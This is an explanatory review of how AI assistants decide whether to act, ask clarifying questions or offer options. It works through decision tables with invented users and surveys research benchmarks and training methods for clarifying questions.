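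These thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so the program should be more certain before opening one. If the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help is worse, so the program should act at a lower probability. LookOut let users set the utilities or just the two thresholds.

LookOut could also help without guessing too precisely. If it could not determine the day of a meeting, it could open the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose the day. Horvitz called this "doing less", but doing it correctly, so that the user has less to undo. A set of short openings helps Luis in a similar way, because he gets a useful start without having to take apart a finished essay.

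LookOut asked users whether they wanted an appointment, and it asked most when it was unsure, because any user could answer. Some users can't say what tone they want for an essay, so an assistant should ask about tone when it is fairly confident that the goal is bounded.

### A decision table

Most of the table uses the invented figures for Dana and Luis. Showing Dana four openings is worth 6, because she would find her tone among them but lose time reading them and waiting for the full draft. If the assistant asks Luis about tone and gets no useful answer, it has to write the same draft as before, which is still worth 2. Asking the question reduces the value by c.

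| Reply | Bounded goal | Open-ended goal | Expected value if the chance of an open-ended goal is p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act: write a full draft | 7 | 2 | 7 − 5p |
| Ask about the tone | 10 − c | 2 − c | 10 − c − 8p |
| Show four openings | 6 | 8 | 6 + 2p |

If the penalty for asking a question is 1, asking is worth 9 − 8p, where p is the chance that the user's goal is open-ended. When p is 0.30, asking and showing openings are both worth 6.6, compared with 5.5 for acting. The assistant should ask when p is below 0.30 and show openings when it is above. Acting without asking is never best, because for a user with a bounded goal, a question with a penalty of 1 improves the result by 3.

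Now suppose the penalty for asking is 4, perhaps because Dana has left her desk and the assistant would have to wait for her. Asking is then worth 6 − 8p, which is less than acting at every value of p. The assistant should act when p is below 1/7 (about 0.14) and show openings when it is above.

The choice matters less near a threshold. Suppose asking a question subtracts 1 from the outcome's value. Showing openings is then better than asking by 0.3 when p is 0.33, and asking is better by 0.3 when p is 0.27. When p is 0.60, showing openings is better by 3 (7.2 versus 4.2). An assistant therefore doesn't need a very precise estimate of p, as long as it avoids large errors.

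The assistant could instead ask a question that both Dana and Luis can answer, such as "Do you already know what you want, or would it help to see some versions?" Suppose asking this also lowers the value by 1. The assistant would then ask Dana about tone, for a value of 9, or show Luis openings, for a value of 8. Subtracting 1 for the first question gives an expected value of 8 − p, which is higher than that of every reply in the table when p is between 1/7 and 2/3. At p = 0.30, for example, it is 7.7, compared with at most 6.6 for the replies in the table. Outside that range, the assistant is already sure enough of the kind of goal that asking would waste the user's time.

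### Actions that are hard to undo

In the table, a draft in the wrong tone is worth 0 because the user can throw it away. Suppose instead that acting means submitting Dana's finished essay through the scholarship form or sending Luis's to his sister. Neither can be undone, so an essay in the wrong tone now loses 10.

Sending an essay without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 for Dana and 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 for Luis. Suppose also that the assistant sends nothing if it asks and gets no useful answer.

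| Reply | Bounded goal | Open-ended goal | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act: write and send the essay | 4 | −6 | 4 − 10p |
| Ask about the tone | 10 − c | −c | 10 − c − 10p |
| Show four openings | 6 | 8 | 6 + 2p |

Acting is now worse than showing openings at every value of p. If the penalty for asking a question is 1, the assistant should ask when p is below 0.25 and show openings when it is above. If the penalty is 4, showing openings is best unless the goal is certain to be bounded, when asking is equally good. A penalty of 4 was enough to rule out asking when the draft was disposable, but asking Dana is now better than acting even with that penalty.

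Often the assistant can avoid the problem by preparing the essay and leaving the user to send it. A mistake is then no worse than it was in the first table. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gave sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that need extra care because they are difficult or impossible to reverse. It also described an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It advised working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking clarifying questions as appropriate.

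### Learning which questions to ask

In a real conversation, nobody can calculate the value of every possible question. M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask valuable questions by hiding information from the assistant and rewarding it for recovering that information.

The researchers started with detailed descriptions that people had written for photographs. A language model split each description into details, such as "the background consists of a blue sky", and gave each one an importance weight and a yes-or-no check. They kept 479 descriptions with at least 20 details and hid between 1 and 15 details from each, choosing important ones more often. Another model rewrote the remaining details as a short request. One request described a yellow caution sign on a pole with two birds nearby, but left out the black horse and buggy on the sign.

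The assistant saw only this request. It put questions to a simulated user who had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. It then wrote its own description, from which an image generator could make a picture. A separate model judged which hidden details this final description contained. The reward was the "recovered utility":

u_rec(y) = Σ wᵢ χᵢ(y) / Σ wᵢ, summed over the hidden details

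Here wᵢ is the weight of detail i, and χᵢ(y) is 1 if the final description y contains that detail and 0 otherwise. In training, every detail had the same weight, so recovering six of eight hidden details gave a reward of 0.75. The reward is closely related to the value of information. If the assistant makes good use of the answers, the total value of its questions is the difference between what it recovers after the conversation and what it could have guessed from the request alone.

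The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model. For each request, the researchers ran 32 conversations and reinforced the behaviour in those that recovered more than the group's average. They trained one version with a patient simulated user who answered every question, and another with an impatient one who could stop at any point and answered about two-thirds of the questions on average.

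The researchers then tested the assistants on 78 new photographs. When each assistant could ask one question per hidden detail and the user was patient, they recovered these shares of the hidden details:

| Assistant | Without asking | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with the patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with the impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% |

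Training made little difference when the assistants could not ask anything, so most of the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses. Training with the impatient user did not help the assistant cope with impatience. When the test user was impatient, that assistant recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the assistant trained with the patient user.

When the trained assistants could choose how many questions to ask, up to twice the number of hidden details, they stopped asking too early, and their average recovery fell by 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points. Training had always used a fixed number of questions, so they had no practice deciding when to stop. The reward also included no penalty for each question to weigh against its benefit.

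### The study with 76 people

M R and colleagues next ran an experiment with real users, comparing the untrained assistant with the one trained on the patient user. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting the data, but later relaxed a time limit slightly, which affected three participants. The final data covered 76 people, who each had three sessions with each assistant, for a total of 456 sessions.

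In each session, the participant looked at a photograph and wrote a request for a picture like it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any point. The image generator made one picture at the end. To encourage effort, the researchers offered a $2 bonus for close matches, though they paid it to everyone.

They measured success by cosine similarity, a score of how alike two texts or images are according to a computer model, with a maximum of 1. For each session, they calculated how much closer the result came to the original photograph or its description after the questions.

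| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, final description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, final image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The trained assistant's advantage was 0.0337 for descriptions (95% confidence interval 0.0159 to 0.0515) and 0.0141 for images (0.0045 to 0.0237), adjusted for the photograph and the number of questions answered. People also answered 2.27 fewer questions with it (1.72 to 2.82 fewer), adjusted for the photograph. The advantage was clearest when they answered three to five questions, and there was no significant difference when they answered none or one.

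The gains in similarity are small in absolute terms but about twice those of the untrained assistant. M R and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score does not establish that people were more satisfied. People answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, but its questions were about 21 words longer and their answers about 17 words longer, so fewer questions did not mean less reading and writing. The trained assistant tended to ask broad questions, such as what the background should include, while the untrained assistant more often asked about one object or asked a yes-or-no question.

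The participants all had unstated intent, because the photograph stayed on screen and they could check it to answer each question. "What should the background include?" works well for someone in that position. Luis has nothing to look at, so he would probably answer the same kind of question about his essay with another "I don't know". M R and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may be uncertain or change, and that extending their conclusions to such cases needs further experiments.

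The assistant in the experiment also kept asking questions until participants stopped it, so they chose when it should act. People stopped the trained assistant sooner, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough. The researchers suggest that future simulated users should also have patience that depends on how much useful information remains. This would be more realistic than a fixed limit, because a real user's willingness to answer probably depends on whether the questions seem to help.

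Neither assistant showed sample images during the conversation. M R and colleagues describe APPO, another system in which users pick the images they prefer and the system infers how to change the request. APPO assumes the first request already contains the essential elements, and its developers found it hard to recover a missing main object this way. The researchers speculate that the two methods could be combined, using questions to find missing elements and images to refine preferences that users cannot easily put into words.

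### The companies' published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should interpret requests. OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new version has a subsection called "consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence of what people want.

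*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warnings against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. In OpenAI's example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think about it, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. By the same reasoning, an assistant that predicts Luis will prefer a restrained essay should show him a restrained opening and let him choose.

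Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, summarises the Spec as telling the model to check with the user if they might not endorse their request on reflection, or if there is a new opportunity they might want. The model should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. If a request is ambiguous, it should cover the different readings where possible, which may be easier than asking when the reply is short. Mowshowitz welcomes the longer discussion but complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

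In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so replying with a single word could be too literal. Rewriting Dana's ending when she asked for a spelling check would be too liberal. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic or imposing its own idea of what is good for them. This is close to OpenAI's warning about deciding what someone really wants.

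Options suit the person looking for a word even if their goal is bounded, because four words take only a few seconds to read. Dana would need much longer to read four essay openings. When reading the options takes almost no time, showing them is worth nearly 10 instead of 6, and the assistant has little reason to ask a question first.

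## Asking clarifying questions the user can answer

Before an assistant can ask a useful question, it has to notice that something is missing and work out whether the user left out the task itself or a detail of it. It then has to pick one question, phrase it so the user can answer, and recognise when it knows enough to stop asking. Even if the question is good, the assistant may use the answer poorly.

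### Noticing that something is missing

Language models usually answer vague requests without asking a clarifying question. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, measured this with VagueBench, a test built from requests people had sent to a commercial assistant. From more than 100,000 requests, they kept 4,930 that an assistant could answer well without a question, and wrote two vaguer versions of each. The first version hides the task but keeps the details, so that a request to summarise an article, for example, becomes "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The second also hides most of the details, leaving only "Help me work on this article". On average, the first version keeps 77% of the original information and the second keeps 19%.

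The researchers gave 250 requests of each type to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No model asked a question more than 8.8% of the time when only the task was missing, or more than 10.8% when most of the details were missing too. Larger models were not consistently better.

These figures may make the models look slightly worse than they are. A reply that answered the request and ended with a question counted as an answer, although many users would be happy with it. Two human annotators judged that nearly all of a sample of 100 vague requests needed a question, but they could see the complete version of each request, so they knew what was missing.

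Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the way developers collect training data leads models to guess what a user means instead of asking. Annotators usually compare possible replies to a single message. A complete answer tends to look better than a question, even if it assumes the wrong meaning.

Their method judges a clarifying question by what happens after the user replies. It starts from factual questions that several people answered differently but correctly, and treats each answer as the one a particular user wants. A model simulates each user's reply to the clarifying question, and the method checks whether the assistant's next message gives that user the answer they want. Suppose four people ask the same ambiguous question. If a direct answer satisfies two of them and a clarifying question leads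 to an answer that satisfies three, training favours the clarifying question. If both approaches satisfy three, training favours the direct answer because it saves a turn.

On three small models, the new method improved F1 by 4% to 5% over training on ordinary comparisons. F1 combines the share of expected answers a model gives with the share of its answers that are correct. The method also improved the models' accuracy in deciding whether to ask a question by 3%.

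### Asking too little and asking too much

A model that asked every user a clarifying question would score perfectly on a test containing only vague requests, so researchers also measure unnecessary questions. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "under-clarification" for answering when the assistant needs to ask a question, and "over-clarification" for asking when it should answer.

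Zhang, Bao and colleagues provide figures for both errors by including the original, complete requests in their test. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, with three ways of getting it to ask more:

| Version of the model | Failed to ask about the vaguest requests | Asked about complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.0% | 1.6% |
| Told that it may ask questions | 52.8% | 42.8% |
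| Given a planning method that estimates uncertainty | 37.6% | 56.4% |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 8.8% | 5.2% |

The model asks clarifying questions far more often when it is told to ask if necessary, so it was already capable of asking. But it then also asks questions of 43% of the users who have already given all the information needed.

In DialogGRPO, the researchers' own training method, a second model with access to the hidden information proposes several questions at each point in a training conversation. The method scores each question by how much information the reply reveals and how good the final answer can be if the conversation continues. It then reinforces the questions that score better than the alternatives. On the vaguest requests, training raised F1, which measured how well the final answer covered what the user wanted, from 0.38 to 0.67. When the score left out the quality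 of the final answer, F1 reached only 0.60, because the model tended to choose questions with immediate benefits.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* tests how well models cope with less helpful users. It contains 1,020 ambiguous requests, each continued with six types of simulated user, making 6,120 conversations. One type gives precise answers and another refuses to say more, and in both cases the assistant should proceed with the task. The other four give vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong answers, and the assistant should ask again.

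The ten models tested made different mistakes. Qwen-2.5-7B chose correctly 97% of the time with the precise user but only 37% of the time with the vague one, so its main mistake was answering too early. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 96% of the time with the vague user, but 49% with the precise user and 15% with the one who refused, so its main mistake was asking too much. Luo, Huang and colleagues conclude that models consistently answer too early, particularly as conversations get longer. The models' average accuracy did fall from 77% on the first turn to 54% on the second and 49% on the third. But the results for Gemini, and similar ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggest that asking too little is not every model's main problem once the user has replied.

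The same paper describes ClarifyAgent, which tracks what is still missing and predicts which of the six types the user is. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised accuracy on the second turn from 58% to 88%. Removing the prediction of user type lowered accuracy with vague users from 86% to 67%, but raised it with precise users and those who refused.

Training on either benchmark could lead an assistant to misread Luis, who does not yet know what he wants. If he replies "sort of, I guess" to a question about tone, the expected response in *ClarifyMT-Bench* is another question, which he may be equally unable to answer. In VagueBench, the simulated user says things like "I haven't decided yet" when a question does not match any of the hidden information. A model trained on such replies learns that it asked about the wrong subject and should try another, but Luis may say the same thing when the subject is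 right and he cannot answer the question in that form. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may emerge or change during a conversation, which their fixed lists of hidden information do not capture.

### The task or one of its details

"Help me work on this text" might be a request for a translation or a summary. "Recommend a laptop" is clear about the task, but leaves out the budget and what the laptop is for. If the task is unclear, the assistant should usually settle that first, since the answer determines which details matter.

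In an example conversation from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, a simulated user asks for short-term stocks for next Monday. The trained model first asks whether the user wants recommendations or a technical analysis. When the user chooses recommendations, the model asks how much risk they want to take, and then whether they are an individual investor. If the user had wanted an analysis of one company, the question about risk might have been pointless.

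The order of questions can matter even if the assistant eventually asks all of them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned clinical guidelines into problems in which a model has to request findings one at a time. For example, whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next. Models reached the correct conclusion less often when they asked in the wrong order, even when they had obtained every necessary finding.

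Whether the goal is open-ended or bounded also affects which details are worth asking about, so the assistant should settle that early too.

### Picking a question

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018), a paper on ranking clarifying questions, uses the example of someone asking an online forum for help with the Ubuntu operating system. Asking which version they have is useful, and they can probably answer. Asking who made their wifi card is easy enough to answer but unlikely to help. Asking whether they run one exact version on one type of processor is too specific, because a "no" or "I don't know" reveals very little.

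The program scores a question by estimating how likely each possible answer is and how much that answer would improve the original post. This applies the value-of-information idea to a list of questions. Suppose a full answer to one question would be worth 10, but only 20% of users can give it. If "I don't know" is worth nothing, the question is worth 2. A second question, whose answer is worth 5 and which 90% of users can answer, is worth 4.5, so it is the better choice.

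Rao and Daumé trained the program on about 77,000 posts from three technical help sites, the questions people had asked about them, and the answers. Ten experts then judged possible questions for 500 other posts, with two experts per post. The experts rarely agreed on the single best question (their agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But one expert's best question was usually at least acceptable to the other, with an agreement of 0.87, so an assistant often has several reasonable questions to choose from.

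Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, studied web searches such as "dinosaur", which people might use to look for different things. They collected 2,639 questions about 198 search topics and paid people to answer them as if they had a particular need, which was described to them. People marked a question "No answer" if the description did not contain the answer.

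The first result was relevant 18% of the time with the original search alone, and 27% of the time when the trained system chose the clarifying questions. The best available questions would have raised this to 38%, and the worst would have lowered it to 15%. These last two figures come from choosing questions with the answers already known, so they are limits rather than results a real system could expect.

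Picking a set of questions is harder than picking one. Huang and colleagues built 5,251 problems in which they know which facts are missing. Suppose a model has to identify an animal that can swim, and the possibilities are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. It may need to ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. If the animal is a shark, the first answer is enough to identify it, but telling all four animals apart takes all three questions.

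In logic problems, models almost always recognised that facts were missing, but they were much worse at judging how many. When two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified the exact set of missing facts more than 40% of the time when there were two, or more than 20% when there were three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

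This seems to conflict with VagueBench, where models rarely asked anything, but the setups differed. Huang and colleagues explicitly asked the models how much information was missing or gave them a way to request facts. In VagueBench, the models had to bring up missing information unprompted, which may be harder for a model that usually answers immediately.

In the logic problems, a poor first question usually did little harm if the second was useful. For 12 of 14 models, conversations that began with a wasted question followed by a useful one ended with enough information almost as often (within five percentage points) as those that began with a useful one. A wasted question may do more harm with real users, who can lose patience, unlike the simulated source of facts.

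### Choosing the form of the question

An assistant can ask an open question, offer a list of answers, or show an example and ask for a reaction. Open questions worked well in M R and colleagues' experiment, where participants could look at a photograph to find the answer. Such questions are harder for people who know what they want but lack the vocabulary to describe it.

In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions that offer several possible answers before a research system begins a long report. Such a system may read web pages for 30 minutes, so a misunderstanding wastes more time than in an ordinary chat. For example, a product manager who asks for "a report about deep research agents" may care only about commercial products. Offering commercial products as an option lets the manager recognise the right scope without explaining it.

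The researchers started with 50 detailed research requests. They removed some of the stated requirements and added preferences taken from the criteria used to grade the reports. They used these to generate 2,347 turns of conversation for training. The model earned a higher reward for a question close to something the simulated user wanted. It also earned a full point for asking one question at a time, half a point for two and nothing for more. A second stage of training added penalties for repeated or irrelevant questions.

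Asking these questions first raised the overall scores of reports from four commercial research systems by 2.7 to 8.2 points. OpenAI's system rose from 36.6 to 44.9, compared with 40.3 when it used its own clarifying questions. Part of this gain comes from the test's design, because the simulated user's preferences came partly from the grading criteria, so the user's answers told the system how the report would be marked. In a separate benchmark that used profiles of real people, the personalisation score of OpenAI's system rose from 5.3 to 6.1. That is better evidence that the questions help, although the users were still simulated.

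IntentRL assumes that the user's preferences are fixed before the conversation starts, despite the "open-ended" in its title. The list of options helps users express what they already want but haven't said. It has not been tested with users who don't yet know what they want, and neither has the use of examples instead of options.

### Knowing when to stop

In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, an ideal assistant stops asking when it has all the information it needs and none of it conflicts. This rule works for a hotel booking, which needs dates, a place and a budget. Nobody could list all the information needed for Luis's essay. Even for ordinary requests, the researchers found such lists too difficult to write, so they labelled each turn as "ask" or "answer" instead.

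*IntentRL* avoids the decision by asking questions for a fixed number of rounds. With three rounds, 43% of the questions matched something the simulated user wanted, but they covered only 14% of the user's preferences. With nine rounds, 36% of the questions matched and coverage rose to 27%. With twelve, coverage rose very little further and the reports got worse. Nine rounds may be reasonable before half an hour of research, but would be far too many before a 500-word essay.

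Models that decide for themselves when to stop asking questions often stop too soon. Because a model can still guess correctly, Huang and colleagues record whether it has obtained enough information to determine the answer, separately from whether its answer is correct. In an earlier medical test that they re-examined, one model got 60% to 70% of cases right from the incomplete description alone.

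### Using the answer

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, argue that the main difficulty comes after a model asks a clarifying question. They trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations about financial tables, some of which contained ambiguous questions. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification. Afterwards, they asked for it on 68% and 71% of the ambiguous questions.

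Their final answers improved much less. When Llama correctly chose to ask, it then answered correctly only 28% of the time. Multiplying that by how often it correctly chose to ask gives an overall success rate on ambiguous questions of 0.68 × 0.28 = 0.19 for Llama, and the same calculation gives 0.71 × 0.18 = 0.13 for Qwen. If both models had always asked when they should, but had been no more accurate after asking, they would still have got most of these questions wrong.

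But the 28% and 18% reflect how well the models chose their questions as well as how well they used the answers. A model counted as choosing correctly if it asked any clarifying question, even one about the wrong thing. In that case, the simulated user called the question irrelevant, and the model had to answer without the missing information. Su and Healey's evidence is also limited to small models and financial questions, most of which require finding or calculating a figure.

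In other tests, the weak point seems to depend on the task. Huang and colleagues found that models solved logic problems correctly when given all the missing facts, so their failures came from not asking for enough. The same researchers also gave several models the same completed set of questions and answers from a 20-question guessing game. Some models identified the hidden object much more reliably than others, so how well they used the answers made a difference by itself.

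### Signs of missing information inside a model

A model may register missing information without mentioning it in its reply. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) looked for this using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing text). They trained the probes to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as a maths problem with a quantity left out or a question about a passage that does not contain the answer.

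AUROC measures how well a probe separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones. It is the probability that the probe rates a random unanswerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance. Across six models, probes trained on one set of maths problems scored between 0.77 and 0.97 on another set. Probes trained on one set of passages scored between 0.77 and 0.90 on another.

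The probes stopped working when the researchers applied them to conversations in which the user gave one piece of information per message. In the parts of the network where they had worked best, they did no better than chance for three of the four models tested, and sometimes much worse. In 74% to 98% of conversations, they classified the user's information as sufficient too early, typically by one or two turns, so an assistant relying on them would stop asking questions too soon.

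Probes trained on conversations did much better, scoring about 0.93. However, a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages did about as well when the researchers compared conversations at the same turn. The hidden states contain the information, but reading them may add little to what the text already shows.

The researchers also used the conversation-trained probes to decide when a model should ask a question. They compared this with using the true labels to decide when to ask, and with having the model first restate everything the user had said and then give its final answer. The table shows how often each model completed the task.

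| Model | No intervention | Ask when the probe detects a gap | Ask exactly when something is missing | Restate before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 83.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 59.8% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.6% | 58.4% | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81.1% | 85.3% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

Perfect detection would have improved on the probe by at most eight percentage points, and for Qwen it was still worse than doing nothing. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining difficulty is in how models use a clarification, which broadly agrees with Su and Healey. The test may undervalue asking, though, because its simulated user kept supplying information whether or not the model asked. A model that answered too early could therefore correct itself later, whereas a real user might accept the first answer or leave.

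The same study included questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. It could not establish whether models represent these differently from questions with missing information. It also did not test whether a probe could distinguish intent a user has not stated from intent the user has not yet formed.

### One request and three questions

Suppose Dana and Luis each write "help me plan something for my mother's 70th birthday". Dana already wants a Sunday lunch at home for eight people, but has not said so. Luis wants to mark the day but has not decided how. These invented replies show how each might answer the three forms of question.

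| Form | Question | Dana, with unstated intent | Luis, with unformed intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "What kind of celebration do you have in mind?" | "Sunday lunch at home, eight of us." | "Something nice. I don't know." |
| Multiple choice | "A meal at home, a restaurant, a trip or a big party?" | "At home." | "Not a big party. Maybe a restaurant?" |
| Reaction to an example | "Here are two rough plans, a lunch where guests bring old photographs and a day in her home town. What would you keep or change?" | "Lunch, but without the photographs." | "The photographs, definitely. No speeches." |

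Dana can answer all three questions, but the open one draws the most information from her and requires the least reading. Her answer to the list would give only the place, so the assistant would still have to ask about the day and the number of guests. To choose between the two plans, she has to read about photographs and a home town when she could have described her own plan in one line.

Luis cannot answer the open question. The list helps him rule out a party, but "maybe a restaurant" could be a real leaning or a polite guess. If the assistant treats it as settled, it will start comparing menus. Adding "not sure yet" to the list would give him an honest answer to choose, and if he chose it, the assistant would learn that his intent may be unformed. The rough plans give him something specific to react to, and his reaction brings up photographs and speeches, which he had not thought to mention.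 His reaction still does not show whether he would have liked the photographs anyway or likes them because the assistant suggested them.

However, Luis can answer some open questions from the start. He probably knows how far his mother can comfortably travel, who she would want to see and what he can afford. Asking about one of these first would make the example plans more realistic, even though he cannot yet say what kind of celebration he wants.

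## Training assistants to explore or finish as the user needs

For the birthday, Dana needs one open question, while Luis needs a couple of rough plans to react to. An assistant could learn this difference from training, in which a developer scores a model's replies and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so what it learns depends on how the developer scores them.

### Why scores for single replies favour complete answers

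Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train assistants, usually scores one reply at a time. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of this with a request for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never asked for. Another asks which splitting tool the user prefers and how to handle errors.

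A judge that scores helpfulness rates a complete but wrong program above a question to the user. Testing the code gives both replies zero, because the program is wrong and the question contains no code. The question scores clearly higher only when the score includes the next two or three turns, in which the user answers and the assistant writes working code.

Replies that are good individually may also produce a poor result together. An assistant could write a strong introduction and a strong conclusion to an article and earn a high score for each, even though their tones don't match.

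### CollabLLM and simulated future turns

CollabLLM scores a reply by playing out the conversation that might follow it. A simulated user replies, the assistant responds, and after a set number of further turns (two in the main experiments) the program scores the whole conversation:

score = quality of the result − length penalty + interactivity

The quality score compares the result with a reference, for example by running tests on the code. The length penalty increases with the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the conversation, up to a maximum of 1. A judge model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The same reply can lead to different conversations, so the program simulates three and averages their scores.

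Suppose the conversations that follow a full essay score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, while those that follow a question about tone score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The averages are 0.3 and 0.6, so training favours the question, even though that reply contains none of the essay.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on three tasks. They compared the trained model with the untrained one, both with and without instructions to be proactive and ask questions. The trained version in this table kept learning from new simulated conversations.

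| Task and measure | Untrained | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an article: similarity to the goal article, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code: programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Solving maths problems: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Writing an article: interactivity, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's reported average improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best alternative is relative, and the absolute gains in the table are only 1.8 to 4 points. Interactivity rose much more, which is less surprising because training rewarded it directly.

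Training also made the model ask more questions in general. After training on code alone, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions in a separate reading test, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

The researchers then paid 201 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. One participant liked that it made them "think of things you never thought of", while another complained about having to repeat information.

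In training, however, every simulated user already had a complete goal. For the writing task, the simulator received a finished article representing what would satisfy the user. Its instructions were to make vague demands early on to save effort, and to end the conversation once it had what it wanted. Like Dana, the simulated user therefore had a completion condition, and saving effort was its only reason for being vague.

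### DiscoverLLM's tree of intents

In DiscoverLLM, the simulated user does not know everything it will eventually want. Kim and colleagues start from a finished story, article or drawing. A language model lists the specific requirements the work meets, makes the list more general in several steps, and arranges all the versions into trees with the most general requirements at the top.

A work yields between five and six trees on average, which cover things like subject, tone and structure and contain about 27 requirements in total. For Luis, one branch might go from "a unique tone" through "personal but composed" to "revealing but restrained".

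Each requirement is an intent. At the start, the user has discovered only some of the intents at the top of the trees, and can discover any other intent only after its parent. If Iₜ is the set of intents discovered by turn t, then

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {v : the parent of v is in Iₜ, and the reply engages v}

A reply engages an intent if it asks about it directly or shows the user something that satisfies it. Asking Luis "what kind of tone?" reveals nothing, but a draft that is personal yet composed reveals that intent, as does asking whether he would like one. The program then checks the intent's children, so a good draft can reveal several levels at once.

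People also learn from options they reject, so near misses help an intent advance. Each intent has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each related alternative in a reply adds 0.25 towards it. Once the total exceeds the threshold, the intent advances one state, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. Suppose "personal but composed" is undiscovered and has a threshold of 0.6. A humorous opening and a tearful one add 0.5 together, and another near miss on the next turn brings the total to 0.75, which moves the intent to emerging.

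The state of an intent limits what the simulated user can say about it, as these invented remarks show.

| State | What the user can express | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered | Dissatisfaction, with no direction | "The tone isn't right, but I'm not sure why." |
| Emerging | A vague hint | "Maybe something calmer?" |
| Discovered | The requirement itself | "Keep it personal, but composed." |

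If a draft fails to meet an intent the user has discovered, the user mentions that first. Otherwise they hint at emerging intents, and if no intents are emerging, they can only express dissatisfaction. They also focus on one tree at a time, such as tone before structure.

### Rewarding discovery

Each reply earns one point for every intent it reveals, minus a penalty for length:

reward = intents revealed − min(0.001 × max(0, tokens − 250), 1)

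Suppose a 650-token reply shows Luis some short openings and reveals two intents. The penalty is 0.001 × 400 = 0.4, so the reward is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. A short question that he cannot answer earns 0. A 1,500-token draft that reveals nothing earns −1, the lowest possible reward.

The reward has no separate term for finishing the work. Kim and colleagues reason that a draft that satisfies an intent also reveals it, so one reward covers both. But this works only while the user has something left to discover. Dana knows what she wants from the start, so no reply can earn a point. At about 650 tokens, her 500-word essay would score −0.4, while a one-line remark would score 0.

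Every simulated user in training began with most intents undiscovered, so none resembled Dana. The model never practised recognising from the first message that someone wanted the work finished. The reward also does not encourage the model to finish Luis's work once he has discovered all his intents.

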